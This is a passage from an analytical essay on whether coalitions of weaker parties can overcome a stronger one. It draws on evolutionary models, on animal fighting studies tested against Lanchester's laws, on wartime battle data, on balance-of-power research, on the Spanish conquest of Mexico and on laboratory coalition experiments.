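Suppose the three individuals have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, and the middle one is deciding whom to support. With an s of 2, it wins 91% of the time alongside the strongest and 67% of the time alongside the weakest. If allies split the prize equally, the middle individual does better with the strongest, because its expected share is 45% rather than 33%. If they split the prize in proportion to strength, it gets two fifths of a prize won with the strongest and two thirds of one won with the weakest. It then does better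 with the weakest, because its expected share is 44% rather than 36%.

Ihara finds that the two weaker individuals unite against the strongest only when allies divide the prize by strength. When losing carries no penalty, this requires s to be above 1. If s is 1, the better odds of winning with a strong ally exactly offset the smaller share. A penalty for losing favours the strong ally, because that choice is safer.

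A group that shares its winnings equally may have fewer revolts, because even weak individuals can then profit from siding with a bully. This would make foragers' equality difficult to explain if it depends on both coalitions of the weak and equal sharing among allies. But the model assumes that a strong ally will share equally, which is doubtful when that ally is the bully.

When the two weaker individuals unite, the strongest can do worse on average than one or both of them. Natural selection would then favour less aggressive or physically weaker individuals. Ihara considers this a possible reason the canine teeth of early human ancestors became smaller.

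### Avoiding a bully instead of fighting

Subordinates may also be able to level a hierarchy without a coalition. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) models individuals who visit each other and compete over a resource. Each can be aggressive or give way. When the individuals are unranked, they settle on a convention that prevents fights, such as hosts always giving way to visitors. The model then adds ranks, so that the higher-ranking individual wins every fight and receives a payoff of f.

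If visitors and hosts meet at random, the convention begins to break down when f reaches the payoff for giving way to an aggressor, which is 0.4 in the main simulations. Above 0.4, the top-ranked individual gains more by fighting than by giving way, even against an aggressive opponent, so it becomes a bully who never gives way. As f rises further, more individuals do the same. In a group of 20, the convention collapses when f is near 0.7, and the top half are then always aggressive and the bottom half always submissive.

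The results change when individuals learn from experience whom to visit. The first bully still appears when f reaches 0.4, but others stop visiting the bullies, and most of the group keeps to the convention even at the maximum f of 1. At most about 20% of the group become bullies. Nobody has to organize a revolt, persuade others to join or trust an ally afterwards, so the joining and stability conditions do not apply.

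Avoidance protects individuals only partly, because a bully can still visit others. The lowest-ranking individual receives visits from everyone above it and usually gives way to them. In this version, bullies also keep their rank no matter how isolated they become.

Foley and colleagues added a version in which an individual's rank depends on the payoffs it has accumulated. Cooperative individuals attract visitors, collect high payoffs and rise in rank. Some of them then become aggressive, others begin to avoid them, and they lose their power. No hierarchy lasts, and payoffs even out in the long run, although at any moment the higher-ranking individual is certain to win a fight. This form of leveling does not require the weak to win any fight, so it has no winning threshold, but it works only if the strong individual's power depends on dealings that others can refuse.

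## What animal fights and alliances show

Most of these models assume an exponent for how steeply a group's fighting strength rises with its numbers. Gavrilets and colleagues used the square law, an exponent of 2, in their affinity model, and in Gavrilets's later model bystanders mainly helped victims when the exponent was 3 or more. Biologists have tried to measure the exponent in only a few species, and their results point to values below 2.

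### Counting deaths in ant and termite battles

We can't work out the exponent just from who won a battle, because the result also depends on how strong each fighter is. The number of deaths on each side is more informative. Suppose 40 termites fight 10 equally strong ones until all 10 are dead. The larger side loses 10 members under the linear law but only one or two under the square law. If it lost four, the exponent would be about 1.4.

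Plowes and Adams took this approach in 2005, setting fire ants against each other in different ratios. They found that a group's fighting ability rose roughly in proportion to its numbers, so the exponent was close to 1.

Clifton, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite*, staged 27 battles between colonies of a Costa Rican termite. Each battle put 50 workers in a small dish, split 40 to 10, 25 to 25 or 10 to 40. The researchers paired six colonies and ran each split three times per pair. They painted some of the termites to show which colony they came from. They also kept termites from a single colony together for 12 hours, and at most two died. Natural deaths matter because the square law predicts so few deaths on the larger side that a handful of natural ones could hide the pattern.

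The larger side had an advantage, but a smaller one than the square law predicts. The videos also showed a different mechanism from the one behind that law. Each worker killed at a higher rate when its nestmates were nearby, whereas Lanchester assumed a constant rate. An exponent that arises in this way depends on how much each extra nestmate helps, so it may not hold for groups of other sizes.

The termites in these battles all belonged to one species, so individuals on the two sides were about equally strong. In her dissertation, *Termite Weapons and Warfare* (2022), Clifton also staged battles between species. She found that numbers may matter a lot in battles within a species, but that the trade-off between numbers and individual strength is more complicated in battles between species.

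An individual's fighting strength may depend on the numbers on each side. *Fight tactics in wood ants* (2011) describes ants that fight harder when their own group is small. A lone individual who responded in the same way would be stronger against ten opponents than its one-on-one fights suggest, so the coalition would gain less from its numbers. The wood ants suffered their heaviest losses against opponents that were both numerous and large.

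### Twenty meat ants against two hundred

Members of one species usually don't differ enough in strength to test whether numbers can overcome a large gap. In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) put 20 Australian meat ants in a container with 5 to 200 Argentine ants. A meat ant is about four times as long as an Argentine ant and nearly 40 times as heavy, according to the science news site ZME Science. The meat ants won every battle and killed all their opponents within 24 hours, even when outnumbered ten to one.

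This result limits the exponent if strength is proportional to mass. Under the square law, odds of ten to one would cancel out a strength ratio of 100, so the meat ants would have lost with a ratio of 40. They could win only if the exponent was below about 1.6. Their victory also fits the version of Lanchester's model in which attackers get in each other's way, where the threshold is 24 with the values in the earlier example. But mass is a rough guide to strength, and the square law could still hold if a meat ant is more than 100 times as strong as an Argentine ant.

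The experiment gives firmer evidence about terrain. Some containers were bare, and others had narrow wooden strips glued to the floor, which made it harder for the Argentine ants to surround an opponent. More meat ants died as the number of Argentine ants rose, but fewer died in the containers with strips. Because the researchers chose the terrain, the comparison is cleaner than any that military historians can make between battlefields.

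Lymbery and colleagues had first tried the idea in *Age of Empires II*, a video game in which players command medieval armies. A Teutonic Knight, a strong unit, lost to five or more weaker swordsmen. Under any of Lanchester's power laws, the outcome depends on the ratio between the two sides' numbers and not on their total size, so nine knights should have matched roughly 36 to 45 swordsmen. *Ant warfare*, the researchers' account for general readers, reports that nine knights could beat up to about 50 on open ground. When water barriers funnelled the swordsmen, the nine knights beat 70. The game's designers did not program Lanchester's laws into it, so this is a fair test of whether the laws emerge from many separate duels, though it does not show how living animals fight.

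### Reef fish that displace each other

A study of reef fish comes closest to the case of one strong individual against several weaker ones. Černý, Lee and colleagues (2018) watched 23 kinds of fish off Mo'orea in French Polynesia for *Applying Lanchester's laws to the interspecific competition of coral reef fish*. They recorded 485 occasions on which a fish or group of one species drove away fish of another species. The sides differed in number in 83 of these encounters, and in 82 of those a single fish faced several.

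Černý and colleagues used a species' typical body mass as the measure of individual strength and counted how often each law picked the winner. Because muscle strength may grow more slowly than mass, they repeated the test with mass raised to the power 2/3. That is the same as keeping mass as it is and raising the exponent on numbers by half, from 1 to 1.5 or from 2 to 3. Their results can therefore go on a single scale:

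| Exponent on numbers | Outcomes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 (body mass alone) | 70% |
| 1 (linear law) | 66% |
| 1.5 | 57% |
| 2 (square law) | 49% |
| 3 | 36% |
| Numbers alone | 23% |

The more weight a model gives to numbers, the worse it does. The larger side won only 23% of the encounters, so a rule that always picked the smaller side would have been right 77% of the time and beaten every model in the table. Greater numbers are unlikely to be a handicap in themselves. A more likely explanation is that a lone fish seldom approaches a group, or waits for one to arrive, unless it expects to get its way. If so, the encounters are as much evidence of which fish take part as of what decides the result.

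Body mass was also a poor measure of strength. In one-on-one encounters, heavier species were not significantly more dominant. Černý and colleagues suggest that aggressiveness may matter more, as Plowes and Adams had suggested for fire ants. Body mass alone predicted the winner correctly in 11 encounters where the linear law did not, and eight of these involved the dusky farmerfish, which defends its territory fiercely. Without that species, the linear law does better than body mass alone. The square law fails whether or not the species is included. These fish only had to move aside, so the study cannot show how much numbers would matter in a fight that injured or killed them.

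### When larger groups lose

Many more studies examine fights between groups than try to measure an exponent. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* (Gareta García, van de Waal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of species that include wolves, lions, hyenas, meerkats and monkeys. Larger groups won more often than chance would predict in 25 of the studies (76%), and seven of the others found no detectable effect of size. The review classifies each study only by whether larger groups had an advantage, so it supports the general claim that numbers help but cannot distinguish an exponent of 1/2 from one of 2.

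The remaining study found that smaller groups of vervet monkeys usually beat larger ones. To find out why, Gareta García and colleagues examined vervet groups in South Africa. The smallest group was most often spread over 20 to 50 metres, and the largest over more than 100. When two groups met, the more compact one was more likely to win. This fits the combat models, in which attackers who arrive separately lose much of their advantage.

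Gareta García and colleagues then built a model in which a group spreads out when it has too many members to feed in one tree. Members far from a fight need more effort to reach it, but all members share the food if their group wins, including those who stayed away. Each monkey joins only if it expects to gain more than it loses by joining, so a large group may send few fighters. Larger groups win under most conditions in the model, but they can lose when food patches are small.

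A group's composition can matter as well as its size. *Assessment during Intergroup Contests* (Green, Briffa and Cant, 2021) calls group size the best-supported single measure of a group's fighting ability, but notes that wolf packs with more males could beat larger packs. *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success* (Green, Thompson and Cant, 2022) used 19 years of records on banded mongooses and found that the number of males and the age of the oldest male affected the chance of victory most. The paper suggests that old males may help because they have been in more fights.

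Green, Briffa and Cant also argue that groups with a hierarchy suffer less from free riding, because high-ranking members get most of the benefits of winning and so make up for those who hold back. A leveling coalition loses much of this advantage because the individual it wants to bring down is the one who usually has the most to gain when the group wins.

### Who chooses to fight

Chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups, so a party that hears a stranger has good reason to compare numbers before approaching. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that when researchers played recordings of an unfamiliar male's call to wild chimpanzees, only parties with at least three adult males approached. In *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle*, Wilson, Britton and Franks (2002) showed that a model based on the square law predicts which parties are willing to enter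 a contest. When there are several chimpanzees on each side, the model predicts that a party should enter only if it outnumbers the other by at least 1.5 to 1. That ratio is an extrapolation, since the recordings imitated a single male.

The risk to each male may explain why two hold back even though they outnumber a lone caller. In the version of the square law that includes chance, two fighters would beat one equally able opponent 83% of the time, but each would have a 25% chance of being killed. A third fighter raises the chance of winning only to 96% but halves each one's risk, to 12.5%. Real chimpanzees can retreat, which lowers these risks, but the caller may have companions nearby. If chimpanzees hold back because of this danger, their joining threshold is lower than their winning threshold, like that of the five hunters.

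The experiment measured willingness to fight, so it does not show that chimpanzee fights follow the square law. Chimpanzees might behave as the model predicts because they overestimate the advantage of numbers, or because a simple habit of advancing in threes has kept them alive. Observations of real patrols at Taï in Ivory Coast and Ngogo in Uganda have the same limitation, since they compare parties that approached intruders with parties that withdrew. The parties that approached tended to be larger and to include more adult males.

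Ants can also decline to fight. When Lymbery and colleagues put one meat ant with one Argentine ant, the two often did not fight. When they did, the Argentine ant started the fight and died. ZME Science reports that when the researchers put a group of the smaller Argentine ants with a single meat ant, the group showed no interest in attacking. The species fought readily only when both sides were numerous. Because no coalition formed against the single meat ant, the experiment does not show how a coalition fares against one much stronger individual.

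Animals' choices about when to attack distort any record of natural fights. If weaker animals attack only when they are likely to win, observers will see many successful coalitions and few failures, even if most possible coalitions would fail. A high success rate is then evidence that the animals judge their chances well, but little evidence of how strong a target they could beat.

### Baboon and macaque coalitions

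The coalitions of wild male baboons are small and mostly middle-ranking. Fighting ability offers a simple explanation for both. Suppose that in a group of ten each male is 10% weaker than the one above him and that allies' strengths add up. The fifth and sixth males together have 1.25 times the top male's strength, while the ninth and tenth have only 0.82 times his strength. Two males from the middle can therefore beat him without having to organize a larger group. Pandit and van Schaik's model does not reproduce this pattern because it measures a male's strength by his share of fertilizations.

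Pandit and van Schaik also report that male baboons form coalitions in East Africa but not in southern Africa. This could fit the model if top males in southern Africa keep a larger share of the fertilizations. But different kinds of baboon live in the two regions, and they may differ in temperament or other traits that affect whether males cooperate. Comparing two regions cannot separate these explanations.

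The 2014 test covered a wider range of conditions. *How males form coalitions against group rivals* reports 393 coalitions among Assamese and Barbary macaques in 3,645 hours of observation, or about one every nine hours. The researchers chose the two species to cover the full range of contest potential, which they estimated from how well males can tell when females are fertile. They sorted the coalitions into five types by the participants' ranks and the purpose of the attack, and checked whether each type occurred where the model predicts it.

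The results only partly fit the model. One mismatch concerns coalitions that raise their members' ranks, which the model predicts when the contest potential is fairly high. The researchers argue that such coalitions can also benefit their members at middle to low values, because higher status may bring later gains. In the earlier example with a contest potential of 0.1, the third-ranking male gained slightly less than he lost by moving up one place, but he would gain more than he lost if he kept the new rank for a second mating season.

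This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to test, because observers would need to know how long each male keeps his new rank before they could say whether a coalition was profitable. The researchers also point to two influences that the model leaves out. Males prefer to ally with those they have bonded with, and females' choice of mates may affect which males become targets.

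### Female power in bonobos and spotted hyenas

Male bonobos are larger than females, but females often outrank them. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Martin Surbeck and colleagues, 2025) draws on nearly 30 years of observations of six wild communities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Females won 1,099 of 1,786 conflicts with males, or about 62%. On average, they outranked about 70% of the males in their community. Females directed 85% of their coalitions at males.

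Surbeck and colleagues tested three explanations for this power, and the data supported only one, female coalitions. Females had more power over males where and when they formed coalitions more often. One of the other explanations was that females gain influence because males cannot easily tell when females are fertile and so cannot control mating by force. The other was that winning or losing one fight affects an animal's chances in the next, which can lift some females above males without any alliance.

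That pattern would be expected if coalitions create female power, but it is a correlation. Power could also lead to more coalitions, because females who already outrank most males risk less when they attack one. Both may be true, since females who win together have more reason to support each other again, as in the affinity model. The case is still useful evidence about stability, because the females' coalitions have not collapsed into a struggle to replace the males at the top, even though many of the allies are not close relatives, since female bonobos usually leave the community they were born in.

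Spotted hyenas show that support can matter even when no coalition attacks. In a 2019 study, Colin Vullioud, Eve Davidian and colleagues looked at encounters between pairs of hyenas in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater and estimated how many other clan members would likely back each animal. The one with more potential supporters tended to dominate, whatever its sex or body mass. Females usually dominated males because they had more supporters. Most males leave the clan they grew up in and lose their relatives' support.

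In these encounters the supporters did not have to fight, and often did not have to be there. This is close to Hobbes's test of deterrence. It also eases the problem of joining, because supporters take no risk while the threat works. But the threat depends on what the target has learned to expect. A newcomer with no experience of the clan, or an animal strong enough not to fear the supporters, might ignore it.

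Neither species shows how strong an individual can become before such support fails. Male bonobos outweigh females by less than half, so they are probably well under twice as strong. Two females could beat a male up to four times as strong as either of them under the square law, and up to twice as strong under the linear law. Even if the combat model's exponent is 1/2, the threshold is 1.4 times for two females and 1.7 times for three. The bonobos' success is therefore compatible with all these models. Spotted hyenas of the two sexes are even closer in size, and male baboons or macaques in the same group do not differ enough in strength to reach the upper thresholds either. To match ten others under the linear law, a male baboon would have to be ten times as strong as a typical male of his species.

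## What wars and alliances between states show

States differ in strength far more than members of one animal species do, and records of their wars go back thousands of years. Military analysts have used battle records to measure how much larger numbers help, and political scientists have studied whether weaker states unite against the strongest.

### Kursk and the Ardennes

As with ants and termites, knowing who won a single battle isn't enough to tell which of Lanchester's laws is right. Comparing many battles helps only if the fighters were equally good in all of them. Daily records allowed a better test for two battles of the Second World War, the German attack on Soviet forces at Kursk in 1943 and the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45.

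*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that none of the basic Lanchester laws fits the data well or consistently outperforms the others. This explains why earlier analysts had disagreed. Bracken had found support for the linear law in ten days of the Ardennes campaign, while *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) used the whole campaign and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fits.

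The laws Lucas and Turkes tested include a logarithmic one, under which a side's losses depend on its own numbers and not the enemy's. If this law held, the numbers exponent would be 0, and extra fighters would not make a side stronger.

Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, describe another analysis of Kursk, by Lucas and Dinges, which counted only the troops who fought each day. The linear law accounted for 62% of the variation in losses, the logarithmic law for 54% and the square law for 29%. When Lucas and Dinges split the battle into phases, such as attacks on prepared defences and withdrawal, all three laws accounted for about 80% of the variation. But so did a model that ignored troop numbers and used only the average losses in each phase, so troop numbers added almost nothing once the phase was known.

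Pincombe and colleagues compared the ratio of Soviet to German losses with the ratio of Soviet to German troops. The Soviet share of the losses rose on days when the Soviets had relatively more troops. The logarithmic law predicts this rise, whereas the square law predicts a fall.

It would be strange if the enemy's numbers really had no effect on a side's losses. One proposed explanation is that commanders send more troops where they expect harder fighting. Both sides then have large forces on the bloodiest days, so a side's losses rise with its own numbers even though the enemy causes them. Pincombe and colleagues accept that commanders do this but doubt that it explains the whole pattern.

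Soviet losses closely followed the product of the number of Soviet troops and the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans used. The linear law would predict this if ammunition use reflected the number of people shooting. But for most of the battle, German ammunition use had no relation to how many German soldiers were taking part, so the army's headcount was a poor guide to how much shooting it did. The number of members in any coalition is likewise a poor guide to its strength if some of them don't fight.

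The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed…* lists nine tests of the laws on ground combat, none of which could establish the square law. Seven of the tests used data from Kursk or the Ardennes, so they are not fully independent. Daily totals for whole armies also combine many separate fights, so failing to find the square law in them is only weak evidence about what would happen if ten people surrounded one.

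### Air combat

Lanchester expected air combat to follow the square law. Horwood, MacKay and Price tested this on several air campaigns in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* and found that it did not. They also found that numbers helped attackers more than defenders.

In the Battle of Britain in 1940, the Royal Air Force (RAF) defended Britain against a larger German air force, the Luftwaffe. Horwood and colleagues use each day's flights and losses to estimate an exponent of 0.8 for the RAF and 1.3 for the Luftwaffe. Doubling its aircraft would have made the RAF about 1.7 times as strong and the Luftwaffe about 2.5 times as strong. Under the square law, either side would have become four times as strong. In the Pacific war, the exponents were 1.3 for the attacking Americans and 0.9 for the defending Japanese. Combining data from separate fights usually makes the two sides' exponents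 look more alike than they are, so the true differences were probably larger.

A lower exponent makes extra aircraft less valuable, but it also increases a side's overall strength, because Lanchester's equations divide each side's strength by its own exponent when the two exponents differ. This favoured the RAF by a factor of about 1.6. If the same exponents applied to one defender against ten attackers, the defender's threshold for winning would be about 12, close to the linear law's 10. This extrapolates far beyond the data, which come from large air forces, but it shows that the threshold might be much lower than the square law's 100.

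The best data come from individual air encounters over North Vietnam between 1965 and 1967. American losses did not depend significantly on how many aircraft either side had, but North Vietnamese losses against American fighters rose with the number of aircraft on each side. The Americans therefore shot down more aircraft when they flew in large groups, while the North Vietnamese did better to send up a few aircraft at a time.

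The Falklands War of 1982 shows how a small force can offset an advantage in numbers. Argentina had roughly ten aircraft for every British Sea Harrier. Nigel Ward, who commanded one of the British squadrons, sent his aircraft out in pairs. Two pilots among 10 or 15 opponents could easily keep track of each other, while the opponents had trouble telling friend from foe. The British also only had to stop the attackers from reaching their targets, not destroy them. Argentine pilots often dropped their bombs and turned back as soon as a pair of Harriers detected them.

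Hiding can help even more. *When Lanchester met Richardson* (MacKay, 2018) describes Deitchman's model of guerrilla war, in which the guerrillas can aim at the soldiers but the soldiers can only fire into the area where the guerrillas might be. A lone individual who hides can gain the same advantage. If hiding cuts each opponent's rate of fatal hits to a tenth, the strength he needs for even odds against ten opponents falls from about 76 to 7.6.

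Greater numbers can still decide a long war. In the first six months of 1944, the Luftwaffe destroyed 2,216 enemy aircraft by day over Germany and lost 2,010 of its own, so the Allies' greater numbers did not make the air battles one-sided. But the Americans flew 11 times as many combat sorties in Europe in 1944 as in 1943, while Germany was fighting on several fronts and running short of pilots and fuel. A coalition that can keep replacing its losses may therefore win even if its numbers give it little advantage in each battle.

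### Alliances against the strongest state

Battles are evidence about the winning threshold, and alliances about the joining threshold. According to balance-of-power theory, when one state threatens to dominate the others, they balance against it, either by building up their forces or by allying with each other.

MacKay gives a simple example of why the strongest might be in danger. Three marksmen hit their targets 80%, 60% and 40% of the time. Each turn, a randomly chosen marksman shoots at his best surviving rival, so the two weaker ones both aim at the strongest without any agreement to do so. The best marksman survives only 30% of the time, the middle one 33% and the worst 37%.

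MacKay and his colleagues get a different result for three armies that wear each other down and care about who is left at the end. Either one army can beat the other two together, or all three destroy each other. The weakest army regains its advantage if each army cares only about reducing its current losses.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over the last five centuries European states often allied against the leading land power, but alliances against the leading sea power were much less common. They measured land power by the size of armies and sea power by the strength of navies. As naval power became more concentrated, alliances against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller, and states allied with the leader more often than against it.

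In an earlier study of Europe, Levy and Thompson (2005) found that great powers tended to balance against the leading state only when it had about a third or more of their total military capability. That is well below the one half it would need to match all the others combined, if strengths add up. If five other great powers shared the rest equally, the leader would be 2.5 times as strong as each of them, half the linear law's winning threshold of 5. So the European powers tended to act while a broad coalition would still have been clearly stronger than the leader.

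Levy and Thompson explain the difference at sea by arguing that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking other great powers' territory. A neighbour of Napoleon's France could lose its independence by staying out of a coalition, while a state that tolerated British naval supremacy could usually go on trading. In the contest models, too, weaker parties had much more reason to join a coalition when staying out meant losing everything.

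The one-third threshold is uncertain, even with five centuries of data. Army size leaves out wealth, training and geography, and another measure could give a different threshold. The data also include only a handful of leading land powers, and many of the alliances against each one involved the same states, so they are not independent cases. A ruler who foresees a coalition may also stop expanding before one forms, and a count of alliances would then miss the cases in which the threat of a coalition worked best.

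### Systems that one state came to dominate

Europe may not be typical. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies of other groups of states, including the ancient Middle East, China, India, Greece and Rome. In these cases, one state repeatedly came to dominate most of the others. Kaufman and colleagues count a state as dominant without complete control, since even the Roman Empire had independent neighbours. A stricter definition would produce fewer failures of balancing.

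They offer several explanations, many of which concern the decision to join. States far from the danger can free ride by leaving the work to those on the front line. Very weak states may submit because their help would hardly matter. States may also be unsure which rival is the main threat, since several may want to dominate, and an alliance against the current leader can make it easier for another to take its place.

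A rising state can make these problems worse by offering some of its rivals peace or a share of the spoils, or by bribing officials inside an enemy state. Kaufman and colleagues draw here on work by Victoria Hui, who studied how ancient China's many warring states came under one ruler when the state of Qin conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BC.

Conquest can also raise the strength ratio. If a state can govern and tax the land it takes, each victory makes it stronger and leaves fewer opponents to form a coalition. The speed of this growth depends on administration and communications, because an empire does not gain strength from a province if holding it takes more money than it brings in. Rivals can try to copy the leading state's reforms, but powerful people at home often resist changes that would reduce their wealth or influence.

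Expansion can also help the states opposing a rising state, by bringing it into contact with new opponents. In modern Europe, Russia and the United States repeatedly helped restore the balance of power from the edges of the European system. Europe's record of checking leading states may therefore partly reflect the availability of outside allies, and the system's original members might not have been able to check every leading state by themselves.

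Kaufman and colleagues have eight cases and at least as many possible causes, so they cannot establish which cause matters most. But their cases are enough to refute the claim that states reliably prevent domination.

### Wohlforth's threshold

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no rival of similar strength. Kenneth Waltz and other theorists expected new challengers to restore the balance soon, as *Unrest Assured* (2011) recounts. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), Wohlforth argued instead that American predominance would be lasting and peaceful.

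Brooks and Wohlforth (2008) generalized this in *World Out of Balance*. According to Stuenkel's (2015) book review, they hold that once power is concentrated beyond a certain threshold, other states no longer constrain the leader's security policy. The reasoning is that a stronger leader takes a larger coalition to match, while each member bears a greater burden for a lower chance of success, until trying is no longer worthwhile. An alliance is also made up of separate states, any of which can change its mind.

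This is a joining threshold. Combined with Levy and Thompson's figure for Europe, it would mean that opposition is rare when the leader is only slightly ahead, common when it is clearly dangerous, and rare again when it is overwhelmingly strong. In the contest model of two parties against a third, the gain from allying also rose and then fell as the third grew stronger.

Levy and Thompson argue that no coalition has formed against the United States because it leads at sea and so threatens other great powers less than a land power would. This explanation and Wohlforth's both fit the years after 1991, but they imply different responses if the United States began to seize territory. Other states would start to unite if they had held back because they felt fairly safe, but would still do nothing if the reason was that balancing is too costly. The ancient cases give Wohlforth some support, since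 Assyria and Qin took their neighbours' land and still came to dominate. But both grew over generations, and their rivals had missed earlier chances to stop them.

Other critics reply that states do balance, but less openly. Christopher Layne describes "leash-slipping", in which states build up their own forces to depend less on the leading state, without confronting it. Others describe "soft balancing", which uses measures short of a military alliance. Kaufman and colleagues report the objection that this term stretches the meaning of "balancing" to include ordinary diplomatic friction.

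*The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), a reply to Brooks and Wohlforth, concedes that the United States can balance any one country more easily than that country can balance it. But it argues that the distribution of power is revealed by whether balancing occurs, not by how intense it is, and that the United States is already fully occupied in dealing with China. Part of this dispute is about how to measure strength, since the United States looks far ahead in military spending but much less so in technology.

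Whether a coalition can check a stronger party depends partly on how strongly it resists. Opposition too weak to win may still be enough by Hume's standard if it means that domination does the stronger party more harm than good. Opposition that merely annoys the stronger party would not meet even that standard.

### The conquest of Mexico

A strong party may also recruit some of its potential opponents against the others. In 1519, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec Empire ruled millions of people, many of whom resented paying it tribute, and it had long been at war with the independent state of Tlaxcala. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards at first but then allied with them. Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and captured its ruler, Moctezuma. In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. Cortés retreated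 to Tlaxcala, returned the next year with some 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, and took the city after a siege of nearly three months.

One explanation, from the geographer Jared Diamond, is that the Spanish won in the Americas largely because of steel, horses, guns and disease. In Mexico, they had steel swords and armour against Aztec weapons edged with volcanic glass, and they built ships with cannon that helped cut off the island city of Tenochtitlan. Smallpox brought by the invaders killed a large part of the population, including Moctezuma's successor.

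Other historians, such as Matthew Restall, give more weight to the local allies. The conquest is hard to explain without them. If 500 Spaniards had faced 50,000 warriors alone, each Spaniard would have needed to be 100 times as strong as a warrior to match them under the linear law, and 10,000 times as strong under the square law. The Spaniards already had steel, horses and guns when they lost in 1520.

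But Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades without taking their capital, so the Spaniards clearly added something, including ships and heavy cavalry. Their first successes may also have convinced others that a revolt could work, which matters when people will join only if they expect it to succeed. Smallpox killed the allies as well as the Aztecs, which strengthened the Spaniards relative to both.

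For the Tlaxcalans, this was a coalition against the strongest power in the region, and it won. It then failed the stability condition, because more Spaniards kept arriving while disease reduced the local population. The Spaniards had been the junior partner in 1519, but they came to rule everyone else. Tlaxcala kept some privileges but lost its independence. Like Zinoviev and Kamenev when they joined Stalin, the Tlaxcalans made the mistake of judging an ally by its strength at the time. The Spaniards never had to be stronger than all the peoples of Mexico combined, because those peoples never faced them together.

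The conquest is also famous because it succeeded, and looking only at famous conquests exaggerates what small forces can do. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528. They had horses, armour and crossbows but no lasting allies. Hunger, disease, attacks and shipwreck killed all but a few of them.

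## What experiments and matches against stronger players show

Researchers can't rerun the conquest of Mexico with one side weaker or better informed, but in a laboratory they can assign strengths at random, repeat the same contest hundreds of times, and change one rule while keeping the others. The stakes are usually a few euros and no one is hurt, so these experiments are better evidence about whom people choose as allies, and what they do after winning, than about how a dangerous fight would end. Unlike laboratory experiments and historical cases, chess and Go matches can pit a crowd or team against a champion when the players' individual strength is already fairly well known.

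### Whom the weak choose as allies

In 1957 the psychologists Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested Caplow's predictions on 30 groups of three male students. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) describes the board game used in this and similar studies. Each roll of the die moved every player by the number rolled times his weight, so the player with the highest weight always won unless two players pooled their weights and agreed how to divide the prize. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the two weaker players usually formed a coalition. The strongest player joined one only 29% of the time, and each of the weaker players about 86% of the time.

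With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the two weaker players could not win even together. About two thirds of those games ended without a coalition, so most players had evidently noticed the winning threshold. In the other third, players made alliances that could not change the result.

Many of the early studies were small, and in some the subjects bargained over imaginary money. Wissink and colleagues ran larger tests with real payments, one in a laboratory and others online. In the laboratory, 156 students in groups of three played landowners with 4, 3 and 2 units of land. A sale required 5 units, which any two players could reach together, so the strongest player was no more useful as a partner than the others. The two weakest players still allied most often.

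Weaker players seem to join each other because people expect shares in proportion to what each side brings. If the sale is worth $100, the middle player can expect $60 with the weakest as a partner and only $43 with the strongest. The weakest can expect $40 with the middle player and $33 with the strongest. Wissink and colleagues found that strong players asked for more, and that weak players expected this and approached each other from the start. In Ihara's model, too, the two weaker individuals unite only when allies divide the prize by strength.

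The weakest player in the experiment had nothing to fear from a stronger partner, because the deal was binding and the game ended with it. The result is therefore compatible with the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, in which a party of strength 2 refuses to join one of strength 3 because the stronger party would later expel it.

People are also keener to have an ally when they are weak. In *Social Exclusion*, participants faced two opponents at seven levels of strength, and both sexes allied with one opponent to exclude the other more often when they themselves were weaker. On average, women did so in 17 of 28 trials and men in 12. People tried to put off the contest by allying with both opponents only at the lowest levels of strength.

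### Allies who expect to fight each other

Changxia Ke, Kai Konrad and Florian Morath tested the alliance puzzle on students in Munich. Two allies faced a lone player, everyone paid for effort in tokens, and each side's chance of winning was its share of the total effort.

Theory predicts that each side's effort in this contest will be proportional to what victory is worth to one of its members. If the allies will split the prize equally, victory is worth half as much to each of them as to the lone player. Together they should make half his effort and win a third of the time. If they will have to fight each other for the prize, that second fight should use up half its value. Victory is then worth only a quarter of the prize to each ally, and they should win a fifth of the time.

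Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, found that allies made less effort against the outsider when they expected to fight each other later. After winning, they also fought each other harder than strangers did. These findings are uncertain because a 2010 working paper by Ke and colleagues with the same title had found neither effect. In that study, 240 students each played 12 rounds for a prize of 450 or 900 tokens. Each ally spent about 16% of the prize and the outsider about 31%, so the two sides were nearly even. The prospect of a later fight did not significantly change how much the allies spent.

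*Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), a Max Planck Society press release, reports that the allies' combined effort was only half of the lone player's, which would match the theory. In the researchers' other experiments, however, alliances won nearly half of their contests, so free riding was generally milder than the theory predicts.

In another experiment, *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), allies who won could split the prize peacefully or fight over it. If either chose to fight, a fight nearly always followed. The 282 students played 24 rounds for a prize of 450 tokens, worth €10. When the peaceful split was equal, 24% of winning pairs fought, compared with 54.5% when it gave one ally 70% and the other 30%.

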